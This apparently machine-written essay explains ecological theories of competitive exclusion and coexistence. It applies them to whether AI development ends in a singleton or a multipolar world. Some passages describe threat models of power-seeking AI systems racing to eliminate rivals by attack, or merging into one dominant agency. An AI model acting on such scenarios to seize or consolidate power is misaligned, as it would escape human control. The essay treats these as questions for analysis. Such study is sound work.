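# How Competing Populations Stay Diverse, and Whether the Same Mechanisms Could Keep AI Systems Plural

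## Competitive exclusion and the question of one AI or many

Competitive exclusion occurs when one competitor eliminates another that depends on the same limiting resource but uses it less well. Ecologists have worked with the idea for about a century, first to explain why one species drives out a similar one, and then to explain why so many similar species coexist anyway. AI systems from several developers also compete for computing power, data and customers, and writers disagree about whether this contest will end with one system in charge or with many. Ecology offers well-studied mechanisms that keep competitors coexisting, as well as cases where one species took over.

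### The exclusion principle

In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, Garrett Hardin (1960) stated the rule as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations that do not interbreed occupy exactly the same ecological niche in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually displace the other completely. Hardin thought some difference was inevitable, since no two populations in the real world multiply at precisely the same rate.

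Hardin illustrated competitive exclusion with an imaginary savings bank with two depositors. The bank pays one of them 2 per cent compound interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, it confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to his holdings. The confiscations leave the ratio between the accounts unchanged, but the interest shifts it in the second depositor's favour every year, so he eventually ends up with all the money. If the accounts start equal and interest is paid once a year, he needs about 47,000 years to reach 99 per cent, but Hardin was thinking in geological time.

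Many ecologists call the rule Gause's principle, after the Russian biologist whose *The Struggle for Existence* (1934) reported test-tube experiments on mixed populations. Hardin considered the credit misplaced, because Gause was testing equations by Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka, acknowledged both men, and never stated the general rule. The naturalist Joseph Grinnell had come closer in 1904, when he wrote of two species with similar food habits that "One will crowd out the other." Gause's name stuck largely because of the ornithologist David Lack, who had believed that the different beaks of the Galápagos finches were not particularly related to diet. Gause's work persuaded him that the three ground finches sharing the same islands must somehow be avoiding competition.

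Competing species avoid exclusion by having different niches. A niche is the set of resources and conditions a population depends on, together with the population's effect on them. Gause gave the example of four species of tern nesting in one crowded colony on a Black Sea island. The sandwich tern fished the open sea. The black-beaked tern flew inland to the steppe for locusts and lizards. The little tern took fish from swampy shallows, and the common tern fished somewhat further out. The birds drove off predators together, but their diets barely overlapped.

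Whether the principle is a discovery is debatable. Hardin himself held that no experiment could refute it, because if two species go on living together, a believer will keep looking until he finds some difference between them. He compared it to Newton's first law, which nobody can test alone because no body in the universe is free of forces. Cole (1960) replied within months, in *Competitive Exclusion*, that such a "trite maxim" could lead ecologists to neglect important evidence. That is a fair complaint against anyone who treats the principle as a finding, but Hardin used it more modestly, to argue that "every instance of apparent coexistence must be accounted for." The same requirement is useful for thinking about AI. That several developers compete today is no evidence that several will last, unless something keeps them different.

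The savings bank's interest rates don't depend on how much each depositor owns. If the bank instead paid the higher rate to whichever account was smaller, neither depositor could be driven out. Ecologists call this negative frequency dependence: a type does better the rarer it is, which protects it from extinction. If the bank paid more to the larger account, a small early lead would decide the winner. This is positive frequency dependence, where a type does better the more common it is, which favours whoever is already ahead. In the extreme case, called founder control, whichever competitor is established first keeps the other out. Gause reported a milder version from botanists, who had found that a plant species can hold new ground against a somewhat stronger rival for a long time just by arriving first.

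### The paradox of the plankton

A year after Hardin's article, G. E. Hutchinson's *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961) described a case in which the principle seemed plainly false. Most phytoplankton, the drifting and mostly microscopic algae of lakes and seas, live on light, carbon dioxide and much the same dissolved minerals. Turbulence stirs the upper water, which leaves few separate habitats, and nutrients run so low in summer that competition should be severe and one species should outcompete the rest. Yet many species live together in a small volume of water, and Saima Sidik, in *Why Are There So Many Kinds of Phytoplankton?*, puts the number of species in the upper ocean in the thousands.

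Hutchinson's main answer was based on comparing how long one species needs to replace another with how long the environment takes to change. Among laboratory animals in constant conditions, one species has time to replace another. Birds and mammals live through many seasons, so each species has to cope with the full range of conditions, and one can still exclude another. Algae, with generations of days or weeks, fall between these cases. The season changes before any species has excluded the others, and the advantage passes to a different species.

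He saw the weakness in this. If the advantage keeps shifting between competitors, species should often die out by chance, but lake sediments show the same few diatoms (algae with glassy shells) living together for centuries or millennia. So he suggested that an efficient species may need a vitamin that a less efficient one produces in excess, or that a predator may hold down one competitor and spare the other. In lakes, some of the plankton may also drift up each year from the bottom, where the species have their own niches. He doubted that vitamins and predators alone could keep tens of species together.

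Later work loosened the principle further. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, built a mathematical model in which any number of species coexist on four resources. They showed that earlier proofs that species cannot outnumber resources all assumed that growth rates are linear in the resources. Sidik reports a more radical suggestion, that cells which barely move and feed only on what is next to them may not be competing at all. This work probably would not have troubled Hutchinson, who called the principle "analytically true" and trusted it because, when the conclusion fails, one of the assumptions must be wrong, and the task is to find out which.

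### Singletons and multipolar worlds

The nearest counterpart to a sole surviving species in writing about AI is the singleton. Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. A multipolar world instead has several independent agents of comparable power, none able to control the others.

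These terms do not correspond exactly to ecological ones. Bostrom stressed that a singleton could contain a great variety of agents pursuing their own goals, much as a liberal state does. If a thousand kinds of AI system operated under one authority, an ecologist would record high diversity where Bostrom would see one singleton. Conversely, a dozen rival companies might sell models that have nearly the same abilities or make the same choices, a state known as monoculture. Bostrom would count even independent agents as a singleton if they all converged on the same fundamental values. So "plural" can refer to the number of independent powers or to the differences between systems, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

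Opinions differ on whether one dominant AI or many would be better. Bostrom pointed out that a singleton could stop arms races and solve other global coordination problems, but also that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilization. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge multipolar outcomes safer. If each new superintelligent system has a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values, a single winner has only that chance of being an ally, while a large population would contain a good number of allies. They concede that prolonged conflict among the systems could reverse this judgment. The argument also holds only if the systems' values are independent of one another. In a monoculture, the systems would either all share human values or all lack them, so having many would mostly stop being an advantage.

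### Elimination and fusion

One argument for a singleton starts from the history of life. Genes assembled into chromosomes, ancient microbes merged to form the complex cell, single cells gave rise to bodies, and some animals formed insect-style societies. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey 2026) describes these as transitions in which previously independent entities become parts of a new unit and come to share a reproductive fate. Bostrom saw a comparable trend in human history, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and thought that extrapolating it pointed to a singleton. The argument continues that AI systems should merge further than cells or people have, because they can copy themselves and could exchange information far faster than people can talk. They would be much less constrained by the difficulties that limit the size of human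 organizations, chiefly communicating and policing members who pursue their own ends. Competition among many systems would then give way to one composite mind.

The biological record only partly supports the idea that mergers could lead to a singleton. Each merger produced a new, larger kind of individual, but those individuals then multiplied, varied and competed. The merger that produced the complex cell, for example, did not leave one cell in control of the biosphere. A singleton would require merging to continue until no separate competitors remained, and biology has no precedent for that.

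Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, draw the opposite lesson from the same history. They expect AI to grow like a city, as a society of many human and artificial minds. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a transition. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes changes in how information is stored and passed on from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. The precedents that Evans and colleagues rely on, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, look more like the first kind. Evans and colleagues also cite experiments in which reasoning models, rewarded only for accuracy, began to produce internal debates between distinct perspectives. But a singleton could also have plenty of this variety, because it exists inside one model under one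 developer's control.

Scholars also disagree about how soon any of this could apply to AI. *Evolvable AI*, a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, suggests that evolvable AI could mark a shift in the units of evolution. The critic Boudry said they "overstated" how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of certainty is no reason to put off cheap protection against serious harm.

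Many competitors can therefore become one in two ways. The first is elimination, in which the losers disappear. This can happen slowly, as with the savings bank, or abruptly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the abrupt version as a race between two power-seeking AI systems. The leader wins outright if it can prepare an attack in less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. In their model, with an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, all in the same units, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 per cent. With a lag of 60 and an attack time of 6, a single winner is practically certain.

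The second route is fusion, in which formerly independent units join into one that acts and persists as a whole. A post on the SL4 mailing list, *trade or merge?*, describes how two AI systems might do this. They build a third system to pursue a weighted average of their goals and give it all their information and physical assets. Each needs to check the new system only once, during construction, whereas separate partners would have to keep monitoring each other indefinitely. If that is right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Hardin quotes a much older, commercial version of the idea from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who observed in 1883 that two merchants selling identical goods would do best to unite, or at least to agree on a price.

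Ecological coexistence mechanisms directly prevent only elimination. An advantage for rare types helps a shrinking population recover if some of it survives, so it would not protect against a sudden attack that left no survivors. It also does not stop two thriving populations from merging. Mutual dependence may even encourage merging, since the complex cell began as a partnership between unrelated microbes. Differences between partners probably make merging less likely. Rainey notes that unrelated partners must align their reproductive interests to unite, and AI systems with very different goals would presumably have more to settle before they merged.

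### Populations, resources and growth among AI systems

Applying these ideas to AI requires deciding which populations are competing. The natural candidates are the model family, meaning the successive versions of one model, and the developer behind it. Developers routinely retire old models, and a company can lose a whole model family and carry on with another. Competitive exclusion can therefore eliminate models while their developers coexist over the long term.

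The resources are compute (the chips and electricity that train and run models), data, and users, who bring in the money that pays for the rest. A chip that one developer is using is unavailable to others, but two developers can often train on the same text. People disagree about whether such differences undermine the comparison with ecology.

Growth is best measured as a change in share of use, because present language models do not reproduce in the ordinary sense. Rainey describes such systems as having "persistence without descent", meaning that their makers retrain and update them, and improvements carry over into the next version. On this measure, exclusion could be quick. If one developer's use grew each month by a factor 10 per cent larger than its rival's, its share would rise from 50 to 99 per cent in about four years. Hutchinson's point about timing also applies here, because new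 hardware, tasks or laws could change which developer has the advantage before then.

An AI system's niche would then include the tasks it performs, the customers it serves, the price and hardware it needs, the countries where it may operate, and its effects on all of these. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, a programming agent that reshapes the codebases it works on, creating new opportunities for its later use. The paper also describes language models, search tools and memory as fusing into composite systems. This is a weaker sense of fusion because the parts were complements and had never been rivals.

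Hardin had already applied the principle to economics. He wrote that a firm that fears losing can form a cartel, lobby for protective laws, or sell a slightly different product, which he called "ecological differentiation". He also thought that a monopoly gives a firm the power to extend it, a form of positive frequency dependence, and that societies pass anti-monopoly laws to interrupt this process.

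### What the evidence can show

Mathematical models show which mechanisms can preserve diversity and under what assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Experiments with microbes can isolate a cause, because the experimenter can remove a resource or a partner and observe the effect. But Gause warned that regularities found in sealed test tubes hold only under certain fixed conditions. Field studies show whether a mechanism is strong enough to matter in wild populations, where many causes act at once and are hard to separate. Forests dominated by a single tree species are a useful check, because they lack diversity where one might expect it.

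Artificial agents, such as trading strategies and learning programs, can show that a mechanism works outside biology, but their designers choose the rules and rewards. Markets are the closest comparison, because AI developers compete in one. The AI market has a short history, its firms can merge or deliberately change course, and governments intervene, so it offers better evidence of the forces now at work than of their eventual outcome.

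## Theory of shared resources and trade-offs

### The invasion test

The equations that Gause tested are still the usual starting point for the theory of competition. Lotka and Volterra described two populations that slow each other's growth. In the form that Badali and Zilman (2020), in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion in a population*, use, and with competition equally strong in both directions, the equations are

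dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ [1 − (N₁ + aN₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ [1 − (N₂ + aN₁)/K₂]

N is the number of individuals in each species, and r is the growth rate of an uncrowded population. K, the carrying capacity, is the number at which a population living alone stops growing. The competition coefficient a measures how much one rival harms a species compared with one more member of that species. At a = 0 the species do not affect each other, and at a = 1 a rival does as much harm as another member of the same species.

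Suppose species 1 has filled the habitat, so that N₁ = K₁, and a few individuals of species 2 arrive, too few to slow the growth of either species. Setting N₁ = K₁ and N₂ = 0 in the bracket of the second equation gives the newcomers' growth per head, r₂(1 − aK₁/K₂). This is the invasion growth rate, the per-head growth rate of a population while it is rare and its competitors are established. It is positive if a is less than K₂/K₁. Swapping the species shows that the rate for species 1 is positive if a is less than K₁/K₂. If both rates are positive, each species recovers whenever it becomes rare, so neither can eliminate the other.

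With carrying capacities of 100 and 80, the outcome depends on a:

| Competition coefficient a | Growth per head of species 1 when rare | Growth per head of species 2 when rare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.52 r₁ | +0.25 r₂ | Both persist, at about 81 and 31 |
| 0.9 | +0.28 r₁ | −0.125 r₂ | Species 1 eliminates species 2 |
| 1.5 | −0.20 r₁ | −0.875 r₂ | The species established first keeps the other out |

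When a = 0.6, the populations settle where both brackets equal zero, with species 1 at (100 − 0.6 × 80)/(1 − 0.6²), or about 81. Together the two species number about 112, more than either could reach alone, because they use partly different resources. Coexistence ends at a = 0.8. Between 0.8 and 1.25, species 1 always excludes species 2, and above 1.25 neither species can invade the other.

That last outcome is founder control. "First to arrive" slightly simplifies it, because the winner is the species that is far enough ahead. If both species have the same r and a is 1.5, species 1 wins if it makes up more than two-ninths of the individuals, or about 22 per cent, so species 2 needs more than about 78 per cent to win. A better competitor can therefore overcome a large head start, but not an unlimited one. Grainger, Letten and colleagues (2019), in *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority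 effects*, found founder control in 13 of 32 laboratory contests between nectar yeasts.

### Niche overlap and fitness differences

The ecologist Peter Chesson restated the invasion test in terms of two quantities, niche overlap and the fitness ratio. His approach is now known as modern coexistence theory. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, give the definitions for two species. If α₁₂ is the fraction by which one individual of species 2 reduces the growth of species 1, and α₁₁ is the same for one individual of species 1 itself, then

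niche overlap = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / α₁₁α₂₂)

fitness ratio = √(α₂₁α₂₂ / α₁₂α₁₁)

Niche overlap compares how much the species limit each other with how much they limit themselves. The fitness ratio compares their overall strength as competitors. The species coexist if

overlap < fitness ratio < 1/overlap

In the worked example, the overlap is a, and the fitness ratio is 100/80, or 1.25. With an overlap of 0.6, species can coexist at any fitness ratio between 0.6 and 1.67, so these two do. With an overlap of 0.9, the range narrows to between 0.9 and 1.11, so they cannot coexist. With an overlap of 1.5, the lower limit is above the upper one, so no fitness ratio allows coexistence.

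Two kinds of change can therefore help a weaker competitor. *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) distinguishes equalizing mechanisms, which shrink the difference in average fitness, from stabilizing mechanisms, which increase how strongly each species limits itself relative to how strongly it limits its rivals. Equalizing alone only slows exclusion. Suppose the overlap is complete (a = 1), an uncrowded population grows at a rate of 1 per year, and the carrying capacities are 100 for species 1 and 80 for species 2. When species 2 is rare, its population halves every 2.8 years. Raising its capacity to 99 stretches this to about 69 years, but it still disappears. Hardin's two depositors were in the same position. Stabilizing can reverse the decline. If the capacity stays at 80 but the overlap falls to 0.75, species 2 grows by about 6 per cent a year when rare.

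*A niche for neutrality* (Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine, 2007) points out that coexistence is unstable even between identical competitors, because nothing helps a species recover after a run of bad luck. Neutral theory, which treats all species as equivalent, explains diversity by assuming that chance extinctions are slow enough for new species to replace the lost ones. The number of species can then stay high while some species replace others. Similarly, a market could always contain several equally good firms, though any one of them could fail.

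Equalizing matters when there is already some stabilization. At an overlap of 0.9, raising the weaker species' capacity from 80 to 95 is enough to let it persist. But when the overlap is above 1, the same change leads to founder control. At 1.1, species 1 excludes a rival with a capacity of 80, while a rival with a capacity of 95 can keep species 1 out if it establishes first. Grainger and colleagues saw this in their yeasts, where more sugar reduced the fitness differences and made founder control more likely. Closing the gap between competitors therefore gives the weaker one a better chance, but it protects diversity only if each competitor limits itself more than it limits the other.

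### Competition for one resource and for two

Competition coefficients measure how much two species harm each other but don't explain why. David Tilman's R* theory explains competition by the resources species consume. Suppose a species grows at a rate of cR − m per head, where R is the amount of a resource in the environment, c is the species' efficiency at capturing it, and m is what the species needs to maintain itself. The population grows until it has reduced the resource to R* = m/c, where intake just meets that need. If several species share one limiting resource, the one with the lowest R* wins, because it can survive at a resource level too low for the others.

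The species that grows fastest when the resource is plentiful does not always win. A frugal species with c = 0.5 and m = 1 has an R* of 2, while a fast one with c = 1 and m = 3 has an R* of 3. When the resource is at 10, the fast species grows at 7 per head and the frugal one at 4, so the fast species spreads first. But as both populations grow, they use up the resource. Once it falls below 3, only the frugal species can still grow, so it wins.

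Two species can coexist at constant numbers on a single resource only if their R* values happen to be exactly equal. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* (Kang, Niu and Wang, 2024) sets out the classical proof and shows that deriving the Lotka–Volterra competition coefficients from a single shared resource always gives α₁₁α₂₂ = α₁₂α₂₁, an overlap of exactly 1. Anyone who uses a smaller overlap is therefore assuming that something else also limits the species, even if the equations don't include it. According to *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025), predators or differences between places can be limiting factors as well as resources, as long as they affect growth independently.

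With two resources, two species can coexist if each has the lower R* for a different resource. For example, two algae might both need nitrogen and phosphorus. The first can live with nitrogen at 1 but needs phosphorus at 3, while the second needs nitrogen at 3 but can live with phosphorus at 1. Together they reduce both nutrients to 3, where phosphorus limits the first alga and nitrogen limits the second.

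Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024) list the general conditions for such coexistence in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*. There must be some combination of resource levels at which both populations stay constant, as there is here. The supply of the two resources must also be reasonably balanced. If the water contains plenty of nitrogen and hardly any phosphorus, phosphorus limits both algae, and the one that needs less phosphorus outcompetes the other.

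The remaining condition for coexistence is that each species consumes relatively more of the resource that limits it most. If the alga short of phosphorus also takes up mostly phosphorus, any increase in its numbers worsens its own shortage, and its population stops growing. If each alga instead takes up mostly the nutrient that limits the other, each starves its rival as it spreads. Whichever species establishes first then excludes the other (founder control), even though the two have different requirements.

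### The storage effect

The storage effect gives rare species a way to recover, which Hutchinson's explanation of diversity through changing seasons lacked. Clark and colleagues describe it as a division of environmental variation, in which species do well at different times and face less competition when conditions suit them. Species must also keep some of their gains from good times through the bad ones.

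In a hypothetical forest with two kinds of tree, each adult of one kind produces five times as many seeds as each adult of the other in odd years, and a fifth as many in even years. Every year a tenth of the adults die, and seedlings fill the gaps in proportion to each kind's share of the seeds. When one kind is rare, its population is multiplied by about 0.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 in a good year and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 in a bad one, so it grows by about 29 per cent over two years. Either kind grows this way when rare, so both persist.

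If all the adults died every year, the factors would be 5 and 0.2. These multiply to exactly 1, so a rare species would gain nothing over the two years. Changing conditions alone only favor each species in turn. To increase, a rare species also needs long-lived adults, which limit its losses in a bad year while still allowing large gains in a good one.

### Why dividing resources needs a trade-off

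Two species can divide two resources between them only if no third species can use both well enough. Suppose two resources arrive at the same rate and an organism can live on either. One specialist captures them with efficiencies of 1 and 0.2, and the other with 0.2 and 1. A generalist captures both with efficiency g. All three need the same total intake, m, to maintain their populations.

Together, the two specialists reduce each resource to a level R at which R + 0.2R = m, so R = m/1.2. If a few generalists then arrive, each takes in 2gR, or gm/0.6. This is more than m when g exceeds 0.6, so the generalists increase. A generalist population on its own reduces each resource to m/(2g). A specialist that arrives then takes in 1.2 × m/(2g), or 0.6m/g, which is less than m when g exceeds 0.6, so it cannot establish itself. The generalist therefore excludes both specialists when g is above 0.6,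 and the specialists exclude the generalist when g is below 0.6.

The threshold is the average of a specialist's two efficiencies. It is also the midpoint of a straight line between the two specialists on a graph of one efficiency against the other. The outcome depends on whether the generalists that nature or engineering can produce lie above or below that line. A trade-off means that getting better at using one resource makes a type worse at using another. If the trade-off is severe, a type that is fairly good at both falls below the line, and specialists win. If it is mild, generalists win. If there is no trade-off, a type with efficiencies of (1, 1) is possible, and it displaces all the others. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI models face real trade-offs between tasks or a better model is better at all of them.

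The figure of 0.6 depends on two assumptions. One is that the organism can replace one resource with the other. *Evolution of resource specialisation in competitive metacommunities* compares interchangeable resources with strictly essential ones. If an organism needs both resources and the scarcer one sets its growth, each specialist is limited by the resource it uses less well. The specialists then leave so much unused that a generalist with g above just 0.2 can exclude them. Similarly, a job that requires two skills favours even a mediocre generalist over specialists in either one.

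The other assumption is that the resources are supplied in equal amounts. A generalist with g = 0.7 then excludes both specialists. But if one resource makes up more than 62.5 per cent of the supply, the specialist in that resource can invade, and the two coexist over a range of supplies. A task that makes up a large enough share of the market can therefore support a specialist that would fail if demand were more evenly split.

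Changing the supply also changes both of Chesson's quantities. In a standard model with self-renewing resources, the same specialists have an overlap of 0.38 and a fitness ratio of 1 when their upkeep requirement is 0.5 and each resource levels off at 1 if uneaten. Doubling the uneaten level of one resource raises the overlap to 0.40 and the fitness ratio to 1.37. Song and colleagues found that changing either stabilization or fitness differences nearly always changes the other, in a direction that depends on the details, whereas Adler and colleagues had treated the two as independent axes. Chesson's quantities are still useful for describing whether a pair will coexist, but they are less reliable as a guide to intervention, because an intervention meant to equalize competitors may also increase their overlap.

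Some trade-offs make competitors more equal without stabilizing their coexistence. Adler and colleagues describe how a trade-off between the ability to use two soil nutrients makes each plant species limit itself more. In a simple model, a trade-off between producing many seeds and being good at capturing space only evens out the species' overall fitness. Two AI developers could likewise face a trade-off between price and quality while competing for exactly the same customers. That trade-off would make them more evenly matched, but it wouldn't protect the one that was losing.

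A trade-off can also fail to maintain diversity because some competitors have more resources to allocate. In a model by Posfai and colleagues that Kang and colleagues review, every microbe must divide a limited protein budget among the enzymes for using different nutrients. Many species can then coexist on three nutrients, provided the supply lies within the range of their preferences. *Nutrient levels and trade-offs control diversity in a serial dilution ecosystem* (2019) relaxed the assumption that all species have equal budgets. Its model grows microbes in batches, with some migration from outside to keep species from disappearing. As the food in each batch increases, the species with the largest budget becomes more dominant, because its early lead compounds for longer. Each species still faces a trade-off within its own budget, but the one with the largest budget can be better at using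 several nutrients at once.

Death rates between feedings can also reverse the result. *Population dynamics of generalist and specialist strategies under feast-famine cycles* (Niimi, Furusawa and Himeoka, 2026) simulates microbes that receive one of two nutrients at random and starve between deliveries. The generalist grows at the same rate on both nutrients. Each specialist grows twice as fast on one and half as fast on the other, so its average growth rate is 25 per cent higher, which should favour specialists. But the death rate during famine rises exponentially with the growth rate. The ratio of average growth to average death decides the outcome. When the generalist's growth rate is 0.4, this ratio is about 29 for the specialists and 27 for the generalist, and the specialists dominate. At 0.8, it is 31 for the specialists and 36 for the generalist, and the generalist takes over. Rarer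 and less predictable deliveries shift the balance back towards specialists.

### Where the invasion test fails

For two species in the Lotka–Volterra equations, the signs of the two invasion growth rates determine whether they coexist. With more species, the signs may not be enough. The usual extension of the test removes each species in turn, lets the others settle, and checks whether the missing one can return. But the others may not be able to coexist without it, just as a predator cannot survive without its prey. The returning species may also drive out another. Song and colleagues note that the species in a community can fail to coexist even if each one passes the test.

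*Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) concludes that the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for coexistence, while Clark and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. They differ mainly in how they define coexistence. Clark and colleagues mean a strong form, in which a community recovers from any disturbance that leaves some of each species alive. A community that recovers only from small disturbances can still last a long time, even though some of its species could not return from near-extinction.

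*Permanence via invasion graphs* (2022) develops a more reliable method for the strong kind of coexistence. The method lists every smaller community that could form and draws arrows showing which invasions lead from one to another. If the arrows never form a loop, the full community coexists exactly when every smaller community has at least one missing species that can invade it. If the arrows form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors competition, the signs of the invaders' growth rates are no longer enough, and their sizes matter too. The method is demanding because ten species can form more than a thousand combinations.

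The invasion test can also mislead when a species has an Allee effect, meaning that its population grows more slowly per head when it is small, for example because individuals cannot find mates. Below some minimum size, the population may shrink. Such a species can fail the test and still persist if it starts out numerous. Many ecologists have taken Allee effects to imply founder control, but Walker and Gilbert, in *Allee Effects and Coexistence*, point to mathematical theory that suggests a wider range of outcomes. An AI service that becomes useful only once many people use it would have the same difficulty, so its failure as a small newcomer would not rule out survival at a larger size.

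The equations treat populations as smooth quantities, but real populations consist of individuals that are born and die at random, so chance can still eliminate a species. Badali and Zilman calculated how long two equally strong species last before this happens. With complete overlap and a carrying capacity of 100, the average is about 69 units of time, where one unit is roughly the time an uncrowded population takes to grow 2.7-fold. With no overlap, it is about 10⁴¹ units. At partial overlap, the time grows exponentially with population size, but slowly when the overlap is high. At a capacity of 100, their rough approximation gives an exponential factor of about 270,000 for an overlap of 0.6 and only 14 for 0.9. At a capacity of 10,000, even species with an overlap of 0.9 are practically safe from chance extinction. For AI, the risk therefore depends heavily on whether the population counted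 is a developer's millions of users or the handful of developers.

Chance affects new invaders most. Badali and Zilman found that a single invader entering a large population succeeds with a probability of about one minus the overlap. At an overlap of 0.9, about nine out of ten single invaders die out even though their invasion growth rate is positive.

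## Theory of rarity, cycles, space and arms races

### Why rarity can be an advantage

The invasion test shows whether a rare type recovers, but not why. If each of two types outperforms the other when rare (negative frequency dependence), the population settles at the proportions where they do equally well.

Sometimes rarity is an advantage in itself. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, give the example of the sex ratio, which the biologist Ronald Fisher explained. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so if 20 males and 80 females produce 200 young, each male has 10 on average and each female 2.5. Parents who produce sons therefore get more grandchildren just because males are rare, and males become more common until the sexes are about equal in number.

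Rarity also helps under niche partitioning, the division of resources described in the previous section. Suppose two foods each arrive at 100 units a day, and each of two types eats only its own food. If there are 10 individuals of one type and 90 of the other, the rare ones get 10 units each and the common ones about 1.1. If every individual could eat both foods equally well, all of them would get 2 units and rarity would bring no benefit.

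Enemies can protect rare types by concentrating on common ones. Crows, for instance, seem to take more of whichever colour form of the adder is more common. This protection requires the enemy to tell the types apart and to switch targets when their numbers change. If it switches slowly, as a parasite does when it must evolve to infect a new host type, a rare type can become common before the enemy catches up. The types' shares of the population then rise and fall instead of settling.

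A trade-off alone does not create any of these advantages. Some female white-necked jacobins, a species of hummingbird, look like the more aggressive males and so get more nectar, but their bright plumage attracts predators to the nest. Falk and colleagues point out that this risk is the same however many females look like males. Both kinds of female persist because the disguise works less well as it becomes common, and the risk only influences how common it gets.

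### Rock-paper-scissors

In cyclic dominance, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in the game of rock-paper-scissors. Claussen and Traulsen (2008), in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations*, analyse a version in which a win is worth 1, a loss costs s and a tie is worth 0. If x, y and z are the shares of rock, paper and scissors, and individuals meet at random, their average payoffs are

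rock: z − sy

paper: x − sz

scissors: y − sx

The replicator equation makes each share grow in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average, A:

dx/dt = x(z − sy − A)

dy/dt = y(x − sz − A)

dz/dt = z(y − sx − A)

where A = (1 − s)(xy + yz + zx).

Suppose half the population plays rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors, and s is 0.5. The payoffs are 0.05 for rock, 0.40 for paper and 0.05 for scissors, with an average of 0.155. Paper spreads and the other two decline, even though scissors is the rarest. A cycle favours the type that beats the most common one, so a rare type may decline further until the type it beats becomes more common.

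Whether it survives the wait depends on s. The product xyz is a convenient measure of diversity, because it is zero when any type is missing and reaches its maximum, 1/27, when all three are equally common. The replicator equation gives

d(ln xyz)/dt = ½(1 − s)[(x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)²]

The squared terms cannot be negative, so the sign of 1 − s determines whether the product rises or falls. If a win adds more than a loss takes away (s below 1), the product rises until the shares are equal, and the mixed state is stable. If the gain and loss are the same size (s = 1), the product never changes and the shares circle the middle forever without spiralling in or out. If a win adds less than a loss takes away (s above 1), the product falls and the swings grow.

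The growing swings are easiest to follow when one type at a time makes up nearly the whole population. With s = 2, scissors shrink at a rate of 2 while rock dominates and grow at a rate of 1 while paper dominates. If rock dominates for 10 units of time, scissors need 20 units of paper's dominance to recover. Rock shrinks during those 20 units, so it needs 40 to recover, and so on. All three types can invade in turn, but each becomes rarer every round because its gains are too small to make up for its losses. Claussen and Traulsen cite measurements that put male lizards with three mating strategies on the stable side and three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* on the unstable side.

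### How chance ends a cycle

In a real population the shares can reach zero, and a lost type does not come back by itself. Dobrinevski and Frey (2010), in *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models*, studied the neutral case, s = 1, in a well-mixed population of N individuals, where any two can meet. In each contest, a copy of the winner replaces the loser. Meetings are random, and since nothing pulls the shares back, the effects of chance accumulate. On average, the product xyz shrinks at a rate of 3/N, so in a population of 1,000 it halves about every 231 units of time. Once one type has disappeared, one of the remaining two beats the other, and only a single type is left.

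The time before a type disappears depends very differently on population size in the three cases:

| Cost of a loss | Mixed state | Time until a type disappears | Effect of raising N from 1,000 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a win gains | Stable | Grows exponentially with N | Enormous increase |
| Equal to a win's gain | Neutral | Grows in proportion to N | Doubles |
| More than a win gains | Unstable | Grows with the logarithm of N | Increases by about 10 per cent |

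Even a stable cycle needs a large enough population, because in a small one chance outweighs the pull towards the middle. In one of Claussen and Traulsen's models, each individual compares payoffs with a random other and may copy it. The pull is stronger on average if the population size N exceeds 21/[w(1 − s)], where w is the weight of payoffs in the decision to copy. With w = 0.45, the critical size is about 233 at s = 0.8 and about 933 at s = 0.95. A different rule for who reproduces roughly doubles these figures.

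When chance leaves only one type alive, the survivor tends to be the weakest, meaning the one that attacks at the lowest rate. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) reviews this "law of the weakest", which holds for neutral cycles in which the types attack at different rates. If B rarely attacks C, then C remains numerous and keeps down A, the only type that threatens B.

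A cycle can also bring types back repeatedly without letting them coexist. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) describes a game in which people may pay into a common fund that is multiplied and shared out. Defectors, who take a share without paying, do better than cooperators. When nearly everyone defects, loners, who stay out for a small fixed income, do better still. When nearly everyone is a loner, a few cooperators can profit in small groups. If new strategies appear only rarely, one strategy takes over completely before the next arrives, but no takeover is permanent. In the long run, the population is all loners half the time, all cooperators a quarter of the time, and all defectors a quarter of the time.

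### Local interaction and the mobility threshold

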